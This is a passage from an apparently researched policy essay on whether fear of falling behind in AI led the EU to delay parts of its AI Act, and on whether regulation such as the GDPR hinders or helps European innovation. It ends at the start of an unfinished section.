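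An invented example shows how the two kinds of assumption interact. Suppose that foreign AI raises a country's output by 10 units and weaker European AI raises it by 7, but that a country relying on foreign AI loses the 10 units and another 5 if its supplier cuts it off. If the chance of a cut-off is p, relying on foreign AI is worth 10 − 15p, so European AI is better when p is above 20 per cent. If the leaders advance so fast that European AI adds only 3 units, the threshold rises to about 47 per cent. Faster progress can make independence less attractive, unless it also makes a cut-off more damaging. If the additional loss grows from 5 to 25, the threshold falls back to 20 per cent. A government could also use foreign models every day and keep a European one in reserve, but it would have to pay for the reserve every year and keep it good enough to use.

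## Has the fear of falling behind weakened AI safety rules?

While the EU was planning its AI gigafactories, it also postponed some of the main duties in the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Several politicians who supported the delay said that Europe must not hold back its companies while the United States and China were ahead. But the technical standards that companies needed to follow the rules were late, so some delay was likely even without the fear of falling behind. The EU left its rules for the most capable AI models in place.

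### How the AI Omnibus came about

The AI Act bans a few practices and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, whose errors can seriously harm people, for example in hiring, credit, policing or medical devices. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, and in August 2027 for AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

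In mid-2025, governments and companies began asking the EU to delay its AI Act. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of ministers in June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. On 3 July, the heads of nearly 50 large companies asked the European Commission to pause implementation for two years, warning that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten "the EU's competitiveness in the global AI race". RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Philips among the signatories. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not yet willing to offer a general delay.

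Over the next few months the Commission changed its mind. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report had called Europe's lag an existential challenge, told an audience in Brussels that carrying on as usual meant accepting that Europe would fall behind. In the same speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he called for a pause to the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks". On 18 November the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a delay because the United States and China were leading the AI race. "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate," she said, as Armangau and Genovese reported in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus the next day.

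Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and in December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* points out that the rules could have started well before those dates. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, preferred fixed dates. They also rejected two of the Commission's proposed cuts, which would have ended companies' duties to make sure their staff understand AI and to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The final law keeps a weaker version of each duty.

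Parliament backed its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by a smaller majority, 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July. It came into force three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have started.

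### What changed and what stayed

The table shows the main dates before and after the AI Omnibus.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
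| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images of real people without their consent, and on AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

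The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It covers apps built to make such pictures and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The AI Omnibus postponed some rules but tightened others, and it gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

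Some of the relaxations are permanent. AI that only assists users or improves a machine's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure could endanger someone. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements there by August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that companies with fewer than 750 employees get simpler paperwork if they also stay under a financial limit. Whether these changes reduce safety will depend largely on the new machinery requirements, which the Commission has yet to write.

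Critics disagree about how much the AI Omnibus matters. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU merely bought itself time. More than 120 rights groups feared "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history", according to European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback*. But they were objecting to the Commission's whole digital package, which included changes to data protection law that Parliament was still working on as a separate proposal in June 2026.

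### Late standards or fear of falling behind?

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For instance, a system must be suitably accurate, and its developer must manage its risks. Technical standards turn these requirements into procedures engineers can follow, and a company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without a standard, the company has to work out its own methods, and a regulator may later disagree with them.

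The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver these standards by April 2025, which would have left companies 16 months to prepare. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to government officials, shows that by September 2025 the first standards were not due until the second half of 2026, when the high-risk duties were supposed to start. The first one, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The new starting date for the listed uses, 2 December 2027, is about 16 months later. The delay is thus roughly as long as it would be if the EU had only wanted to restore the preparation time it originally planned. Companies will have less time to prepare for standards that arrive later, such as those on cybersecurity.

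Many governments were late too, missing the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the law. Without those authorities, no outside assessor could be approved to check high-risk systems. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) quotes the head of an association of such assessors, who said the system could not fully function until governments acted.

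EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argues that industry should not complain about late standards, because companies have so much influence over writing them. This is a reasonable point about responsibility, but it doesn't show that companies stalled on purpose. The standards committee also included researchers, consumer groups and other non-profit organisations. Its secretary blamed the delay on the difficulty of the subject, the need for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission could have written its own specifications instead, but according to the law's preamble, these were late too.

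Fear of falling behind explains the permanent relaxations better than missing standards do, because missing standards are a good reason to postpone a duty but not to simplify medium-sized companies' paperwork permanently. Draghi called for a pause without mentioning standards. When the Council adopted the law, Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Cypriot presidency, called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the simplification campaign to the leaders' response to reports by Draghi and the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta.

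The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), cites both the aim of strengthening competitiveness and the higher costs that companies would face without standards. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of the extra investment that Draghi thinks Europe needs every year, so the savings alone could do almost nothing to close the gap with the United States. But the estimate leaves out any investment that the rules might discourage, which worried Draghi and the companies more.

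The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that the two members who steered the law through Parliament also defended it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" to make it easier to build technology companies in Europe. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the law was about legal certainty and kept the structure of the AI Act intact.

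The EU did not relax its rules for the most capable models, even though CCIA, a lobby group for companies including Amazon, Apple and Google, asked it to raise the amount of computing power above which a model faces the strictest duties. Europe is furthest behind in these models, so if fear of falling behind had been the main cause, one would expect the EU to have relaxed these rules. One reason it didn't may be that nearly all the companies that benefited would have been American.

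This also makes American pressure a less convincing explanation for the delay. The Trump administration strongly dislikes Europe's digital rules, but Brussels denied giving in to Washington, according to eNCA's *Under pressure, EU to scale back digital rules*. If Brussels had been giving in, it would probably have started with the rules that affect American AI developers most.

The EU would probably have had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI even without talk of a race, because the standards were late. Fear of falling behind made governments readier to agree to the delay, and it probably led them to relax the rules more than the late standards required. Ten governments, including those of Germany, France and Poland, have also called for clearer rules for AI in industry and more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*.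 If they seek another delay once the standards are available, they will need a different reason for it.

### Who goes without protection

Suppose a company uses AI to sort job applications. Under the original timetable, starting in August 2026, the developer of a new system would have had to check its training data for bias, test its accuracy, and design it so that a person could oversee it. The employer would have had to put a competent person in charge, keep the system's logs, and tell applicants about the system. These duties now start in December 2027.

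European laws against discrimination still apply in the meantime, and data protection law gives applicants some rights over fully automated decisions. But applicants can't complain unless they suspect that something went wrong, and the records that would help prove it may not exist. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, gave the example of someone who is refused a loan because of a biased model and never finds out. The delay matters less for products such as lifts and medical devices, which must still pass the safety checks in the laws that already cover them.

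For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarifies that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If a developer sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can sell an identical copy in 2031 without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original date, the same system would have had to comply from the start. Developers update most AI products often, which should limit such cases, and systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

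Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, defended the delay by saying that he preferred to "learn by mistakes" rather than rule out every risk in advance. That approach has worked fairly well in aviation, where crashes are obvious and investigators publish their findings, as they did with the Comet. The harm from a bank's biased credit model is much harder to see. The postponed duties include keeping logs and documents that could help regulators learn about such mistakes, so the delay makes Wildberger's approach harder to apply.

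Nobody can yet say how much harm the delay will do. The high-risk duties had never applied, so Europeans lost no existing protection, and there is no earlier period with the duties in force to compare with.

### Frontier models are a different danger

Most of the risks covered by the postponed duties are local. A biased hiring system, for example, harms people where employers use it. Frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence, pose shared risks like those described in models of technology races. A frontier model could help a criminal attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and the victims could be anywhere. It might also act in ways its developer cannot control.

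The AI Act's duties for frontier models remain in force. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Whether fear of falling behind has weakened Europe's AI safety rules therefore depends on the rules in question. The EU has delayed protection against unfair or faulty decisions, but it has not relaxed its main rules against catastrophe.

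### The withdrawn liability directive

The EU also dropped a proposed law that would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. To win damages, a claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which can be very hard when even experts cannot see how a system reached its decision. The AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did.

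The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It adopted this plan on the day the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules in a speech in Paris, and some critics concluded that it had given in. The timing is weak evidence for that, since governments had made little progress on the directive in more than two years. They also had less need of it after the EU updated its rules on defective products in 2024.

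Those product rules cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they can claim only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Someone hurt by a faulty medical device is therefore better off than before. If a biased system turns someone down for a job or a loan, that person gets nothing from the new rules. They have also lost the prospect of an easier lawsuit and will have to wait longer for the high-risk duties to begin.

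### The United States and Britain

American leaders talk about a race at least as much as European leaders do, even though the United States is ahead. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later he ordered officials to remove policies that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. In Paris that February, Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

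In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In September California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Fear of China clearly helped to justify the president's orders, but it didn't persuade senators from his own party, many of whom wanted states to be able to protect children and artists.

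Britain had no binding rules for frontier AI models when the Labour Party won the 2024 election. Labour had promised to introduce some, but it repeatedly delayed the bill. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain had to move fast to "win the global race". A month later Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though its stated reason was that the text had too little on national security and how global rules would work. The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security instead of bias. The institute still tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

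The American case fits poorly with the theory that being behind makes governments take risks. In the simple race described earlier, a leader gains almost nothing from haste. The United States may have overestimated its rival, as it did during the missile gap, or its politicians may have already wanted less regulation and cited China because the argument was persuasive. Either way, a government can use a race to justify relaxing its rules even when it isn't behind, which makes it harder to conclude that Europe relaxed its rules because it was.

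### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the most direct argument against weakening rules to win a race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. He doesn't dispute that there is a race, but he argues that dropping the rules would make a country safer only if three assumptions were true, and he considers all three false.

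The first assumption is that a lead will last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. A country that drops its safety rules to gain a few months gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. The second assumption is that rules slow developers down a great deal. Abiri thinks that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about who is liable can paralyse them. The economic evidence on this is mixed.

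The third assumption is that moving faster makes a country more secure. Abiri thinks it would make countries less secure, first by making disinformation and cyberattacks easier, then by putting biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually by encouraging countries to deploy systems that nobody can control. If every country reasons this way, they all end up exposed. The title of his article refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that a nuclear attack would destroy both sides.

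Abiri's claim is stronger than the usual warning about races, which assumes that cutting corners helps the side that does it. If Abiri is right, a country that drops its rules harms itself even when its rivals keep theirs, so it should keep its own rules without waiting for a treaty.

One reply is that a few months could matter enormously, because a small lead might grow if AI speeds up AI research. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and a benchmark on which two models score almost the same would not show it. A decisive small lead would give each country a stronger reason to hurry, but in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it also usually makes the race more dangerous for all of them.

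AI's rapid spread also creates a problem for Abiri. If foreign rivals can build an equally dangerous model within months and let anyone download it, strict rules at home will not keep it from domestic criminals. Some of the safeguards he defends avoid this problem. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, whichever country's AI the customer used. Safety tests on a country's own models do not protect it from the misuse of foreign ones.

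Others argue that falling behind is itself a security risk. A country without strong AI may be unable to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do, or to judge whether a foreign model is safe. It may also have little say when others write the rules. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have time to slow down and make its systems safe if it had a comfortable lead, but not in a close race.

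On this view, moving fast now builds a lead that lets developers be more careful later. The argument has merit, but it supports spending more on computing power and guarding models against theft at least as well as it supports dropping safety rules. It justifies dropping the rules only if they slow developers considerably and the leader does slow down later. It also hardly applies to Europe, which has no lead to give up.

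Abiri wrote mainly about frontier AI in the United States and China, and his argument fits the AI Omnibus poorly. Delaying European rules on hiring systems does not put anyone in China at risk or give any other government a reason to drop its safety tests.

### Restraint in November 2026

In November 2026, one company near the front of the AI race chose to slow down, and several others promised to cooperate on safety, so fear of losing does not always outweigh caution.

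On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

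By signing the Paris Call, France showed that a government can fear falling behind and still support safety measures for frontier AI. A year earlier, its AI minister had said that Europe could not risk hindering its companies. But the Call commits its signatories to so little that signing it is weak evidence of what France would give up for safety.

Anthropic gave up more. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused public releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

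The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, as is its competitors' work. Gan's model likewise suggests that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a shared limit.

Anthropic is also one of the leaders, and a leader can pause more easily than a company struggling to catch up. Its decision is good evidence that competition does not force every developer to go as fast as it can, but it is weak evidence of how a company that is behind would behave.

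On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. This would address the weakness of Anthropic's pause, because competitors would slow down together. But it would work only if the companies could agree on how to measure a model's abilities and check one another's figures. In December Anthropic offered to help, but warned that OpenAI's preferred measure, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game.

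## Is regulation a handicap for Europe or a strength?

Many of the politicians who wanted to postpone the AI Act's duties believed that rules were holding Europe back. JD Vance told the EU in 2025 that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. The European Commission has long argued that good rules help Europe by building trust in new technology and giving companies a single market to sell it in.

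The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can test either claim on them. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has limited what organisations may do with personal data since May 2018.

### How rules can slow companies down

A small company often pays nearly as much to comply with a rule as a large one. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, which the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to have. That is 10 to 17 per cent of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €2 million, but less than 0.02 per cent for one with sales of €2 billion. The AI Omnibus has since simplified the paperwork for smaller firms, so many should pay less.

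Legal uncertainty is expensive even for companies that want to obey the law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month, while authorities in other EU countries, applying the same law, did not. A start-up that can't predict such decisions may drop a promising product or spend its money on lawyers. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, thinks Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors before they start, whether or not the reputation is fair.

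Limits on data affect AI more directly. New companies have few customers, so they often need other people's data to train their systems, and the GDPR makes that data more expensive to collect and use. Saa-Requejo, who wants Europe to be a second mover in AI, would abolish the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions and much of the AI Act. He would have regulators step in only after something goes wrong. These changes would save companies money but make hidden harms, such as biased credit decisions, harder to catch.

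Companies also release some products late in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to some 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU, adding it two months later, after questions from the Irish regulator. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in Europe about five months later than in the US, and the delay for Meta's AI assistant was almost a year and a half. European customers lost something by waiting. But a company that dislikes a rule has an interest in making the rule's effects visible, and the absence of an American product can give a European competitor extra time.

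### What studies of the GDPR found

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. In an early version of their study, from 2018, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American ones, and the average amount raised fell by 39.6 per cent. The comparison controls for anything that affected both regions equally. But 2018 was a boom year for American venture capital, and anything that raised only American investment would appear in the comparison as harm from the GDPR.

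The study also covered only the first few months. The law professor Anu Bradford points out in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that American venture firms tripled their investment in European start-ups between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion. The GDPR was in force throughout, but 2021 was an exceptional year for start-ups everywhere.

Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied how the GDPR affected company profits in 61 countries. They compared industries that sold a lot to the EU with industries that sold little, because the GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Profits fell by about 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent in exposed companies. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were barely affected, as one would expect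 if compliance costs are largely fixed.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar bias towards large firms among the suppliers of web tools, such as advertising and visitor tracking. They followed more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

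*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47 per cent. Popular apps were lost too, since the number that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Using a model of the app market, the paper estimated that consumers would in the long run lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

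Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had started its first large purge of outdated apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the Play Store on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, while the number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed that spring. They also noted that Europe accounted for less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of its apps.

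The purge probably explains much of the fall in existing apps, but it can't explain why new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too, as Janßen and colleagues found. Apple had begun to reject apps built from commercial templates in 2017, however, so its figures don't isolate the regulation's effect either. The best direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These effects are substantial, but much smaller than the headline figures.

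The GDPR may also have moved companies from radical innovations towards small improvements. Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer found signs of this shift, which should worry Europeans because Draghi thought Europe lacked radical innovation.

The studies show fairly convincingly that the GDPR cost companies money and hurt small ones most. They offer little evidence on whether it was worth the cost, because nobody has reliably estimated the value of the privacy it protected. The findings apply only partly to AI. The GDPR covers personal data in AI training sets, so its costs apply there directly, but many of the companies studied lost money because they depended on targeted advertising, which makers of hiring software or medical devices do not. The AI Act's detailed requirements also cover far fewer products than the GDPR does. Safety paperwork is a minor expense for a frontier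 developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but the results for small companies suggest that compliance could be a serious burden for a ten-person firm that sells software for screening job applicants.

### Was Europe behind before it had digital rules?

Bradford argues that Europe's digital rules came too late to explain its lack of technology giants. The EU regulated the digital economy lightly until 2010, when the Commission opened its first competition case against Google. The EU's e-commerce law of 2000 shielded websites from liability for what their users posted, much as American law did. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and no European company grew to rival them.

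Bradford's critics can answer that Europe had a data protection law as early as 1995. Two other law professors, Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky, think that strict privacy rules held back European internet start-ups in those years. Bradford replies that the 1995 law was weaker than the GDPR. She also notes that the EU's rules have mostly targeted large American companies, which have continued to innovate. This part of her case is weak, because the GDPR studies suggest that large companies can best afford to comply.

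The older history supports her more strongly. American companies already dominated computing in the 1960s, half a century before the GDPR, so digital regulation cannot have caused Europe's original lag. But it could still have added to the gap since then. If, for example, divided markets and scarce capital accounted for 30 points of a gap and digital rules for 5, repealing the rules would not close the gap, but narrowing it by 5 points might still be worthwhile.

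Bradford offers four other explanations. One is that 24 official languages and many national rules divide the EU market. In 2015, only 4 per cent of the digital services that Europeans used came from another EU country. About 70 per cent of European start-ups worth more than $1 billion had to expand abroad early, compared with half of American ones. She argues that without the GDPR or the AI Act, Europe would still have regulation, in the form of 27 national laws, which would be worse for a growing company than one common law. This is a good defence of common rules, but it doesn't show that they have to be strict.

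A shortage of risk capital is another handicap for Europe. European start-ups depend more than American ones on banks, which tend to avoid risky investments. They can often raise their first money, but in the later, larger rounds, European venture funding falls by about half relative to American funding. In the United States, pension funds and universities supply much of this money. After the government relaxed its rules on pension funds in the late 1970s, investment in venture funds grew about tenfold within a few years, by some estimates.

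She also blames bankruptcy law, which in parts of Europe has left failed founders in debt for years. She blames immigration policy too. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, found in 2022 that immigrants had helped found 55 per cent of American start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Meyers and de Streel (2026) add in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* that European labour law makes it expensive to lay off staff when a risky project fails.

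Most of these explanations also concern laws, including those on pensions, insolvency, immigration and employment. Bradford is therefore really arguing that critics blame the wrong laws, not that law has little effect on innovation. Her argument makes digital rules an unlikely main cause, but it does not show that their effect is small, because she admits that each cause's contribution is hard to measure. AI use within Europe also suggests that digital rules are not the main cause, since Danish firms are far more likely than Romanian ones to use AI under the same EU rules.

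### Can Europe gain by exporting its rules?

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive by forcing them to find better ways of working. Meyers and de Streel, whose project had support from Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators, review the research that followed. There is reasonable evidence that rules can steer innovation in a chosen direction, and sometimes cause innovation that would not otherwise have happened. The evidence that rules make firms more productive overall is disputed. Almost all of it concerns pollution, which is much easier to measure than fairness or privacy.

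A rule is more valuable to the companies that already follow it if their foreign competitors have to follow it too. Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies want to sell to the EU's 450 million people, and many find it cheaper to make one product that meets European rules than to make two. Suppose that following a European rule everywhere costs a company $8 million a year. If a separate European version would cost $12 million, the company applies the rule worldwide. If it would cost only $3 million, the company applies the rule only in Europe. If the company earns less than $3 million in the European market, it leaves that market.

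The GDPR is the standard example of EU rules spreading abroad. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft extended many of its protections to users elsewhere, and countries such as Brazil passed similar laws. But European companies gained little from this. The Commission had hoped the law would create a European industry in privacy technology, but Meyers and de Streel report that the United States now leads in it. Europe's early lead in green technology has largely passed to China. Meyers and de Streel think EU chemicals rules did help European producers compete with cheaper Chinese ones, by moving the competition from price to safety.

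In AI the effect looks weaker. In August 2025 Bradford (2025) named Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as countries working on AI laws, and urged Europe to lead while the United States retreated. Canada's bill had already lapsed that January. By the end of 2025 Australia had dropped its plan for compulsory safeguards, and India had decided it didn't need a new law for now. South Korea did pass a law with special duties for "high-impact" AI, which took effect in January 2026 and resembles the AI Act. But Huq (2025) argues that governments facing the same problem may adopt the same solutions, so similar laws don't prove that Europe influenced them.

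American pressure works against the Brussels effect too. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to their digital rules. The EU also gave other countries less reason to copy its duties for high-risk AI systems by postponing them in the AI Omnibus.

How companies respond to the AI Act probably depends on which part is at issue. A developer trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so it has little reason to limit its tests for dangerous abilities to the European release. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety policies in 2023, two years before the code, so their safety practices can't all be attributed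 to European rules. A hiring system is much easier to adapt to each country, and its maker can switch off the European safeguards elsewhere. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe until they choose to enter, as Google did with Bard and Meta did with its assistant.

### The rise and fall of Europe's mobile phones

The GSM mobile phone standard is the best example of common rules helping European companies lead. In the 1980s, someone who bought a mobile phone in Britain could not use it in France or West Germany because the countries had incompatible systems. Manufacturers faced small, separate markets, as they did for telephone exchanges.

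European telephone authorities began work on a common digital system in 1982, with Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson closely involved. In 1987 operators from 13 countries promised to open GSM networks by 1991, and the European Community reserved radio frequencies for them. This assured manufacturers of customers before they built the equipment. The first network opened in Finland in 1991.

The United States let operators choose among several systems, so for once American manufacturers had a more fragmented home market than European ones. GSM, the common European standard, spread to most of the world, and in 1998 Nokia became the largest maker of mobile phones. Meyers and de Streel credit the common standard with much of Nokia's and Ericsson's success. Good products also mattered, since every European manufacturer could use the standard and most did not become world leaders.

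The American approach had an advantage that took longer to appear. It let the Californian company Qualcomm develop a different radio technology, which could fit more calls into the same frequencies. The next generation of networks used Qualcomm's basic method, even in Europe. A government that imposes a standard too early can shut out a better technology, and this danger is greater in AI than it was in telephones because AI methods change within months.

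Nokia's lead lasted until about 2012. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and customers began to choose phones for their software and apps, which were Nokia's weakness. The first iPhone was a GSM phone, so Apple benefited from the European standard as much as Nokia had. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014, and Ericsson had already left the market. Both companies are still among the world's largest makers of network equipment, where common standards matter more than apps.

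Supporters of the AI Act often cite the GSM mobile phone standard, but it was a different kind of rule. It specified how companies should connect their equipment and banned very little. Saa-Requejo, a severe critic of the AI Act, proposes common standards for switching between AI models, which would be the closest equivalent. The precedent for these is an EU law that forced banks to open their payment systems to new competitors. A person can consistently think that Europe has too many safety rules for AI and too few rules on competition.

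### Certificates that help to sell a product

Aircraft certification is closer to what the AI Act attempts. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, a regulator has to certify that the design is safe. Passengers can't judge this for themselves, and a crash involving one manufacturer's plane can frighten people away from other manufacturers' planes too. Because American and European regulators have strict procedures and largely accept each other's findings, an Airbus that passes in Europe can fly almost anywhere.

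Without that trust, China's C919 is hard to sell abroad. The aircraft competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737, and entered service in 2023 with a Chinese certificate. In 2025 the head of the EU's aviation regulator, Florian Guillermet, said that European approval was still three to six years away. Until then European airlines can't fly it, and many airlines elsewhere are unlikely to buy it. Certification protects both Airbus and Boeing from newcomers, but it doesn't give Airbus an advantage over Boeing, which has to meet similar standards.

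Weak oversight makes a regulator's certificates less valuable to its own country's manufacturers, as happened to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. The European regulator no longer took the American findings on trust. It carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the Americans did.

Many other European products carry the CE mark, which indicates that they meet EU safety rules. Meyers and de Streel think its credibility has helped European makers of medical and industrial equipment sell abroad. But the French company PIP sold CE-marked breast implants filled with industrial silicone until 2010, even though an outside body had checked its quality system. High-risk AI systems will carry the same mark. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the AI Act lets developers assess their own systems, so a foreign buyer will learn less from the mark than from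 an aircraft certificate.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy that works with the Commission's AI Office, expects the AI Act to speed up the use of AI. A hospital or bank that checks a system in advance is less likely to withdraw it after a scandal, and a company that follows one European rulebook avoids a patchwork of laws like that of the American states. Orlowski, in *Running the Wrong Race*, suggests that Europe could sell AI assurance, the independent testing of AI systems, much as it sells industrial machinery. But he warns that rules "without capacity" only manage a country's dependence on others. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with evidence that customers prefer AI that complies with European law or would pay more for it.

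### When does a rule help?

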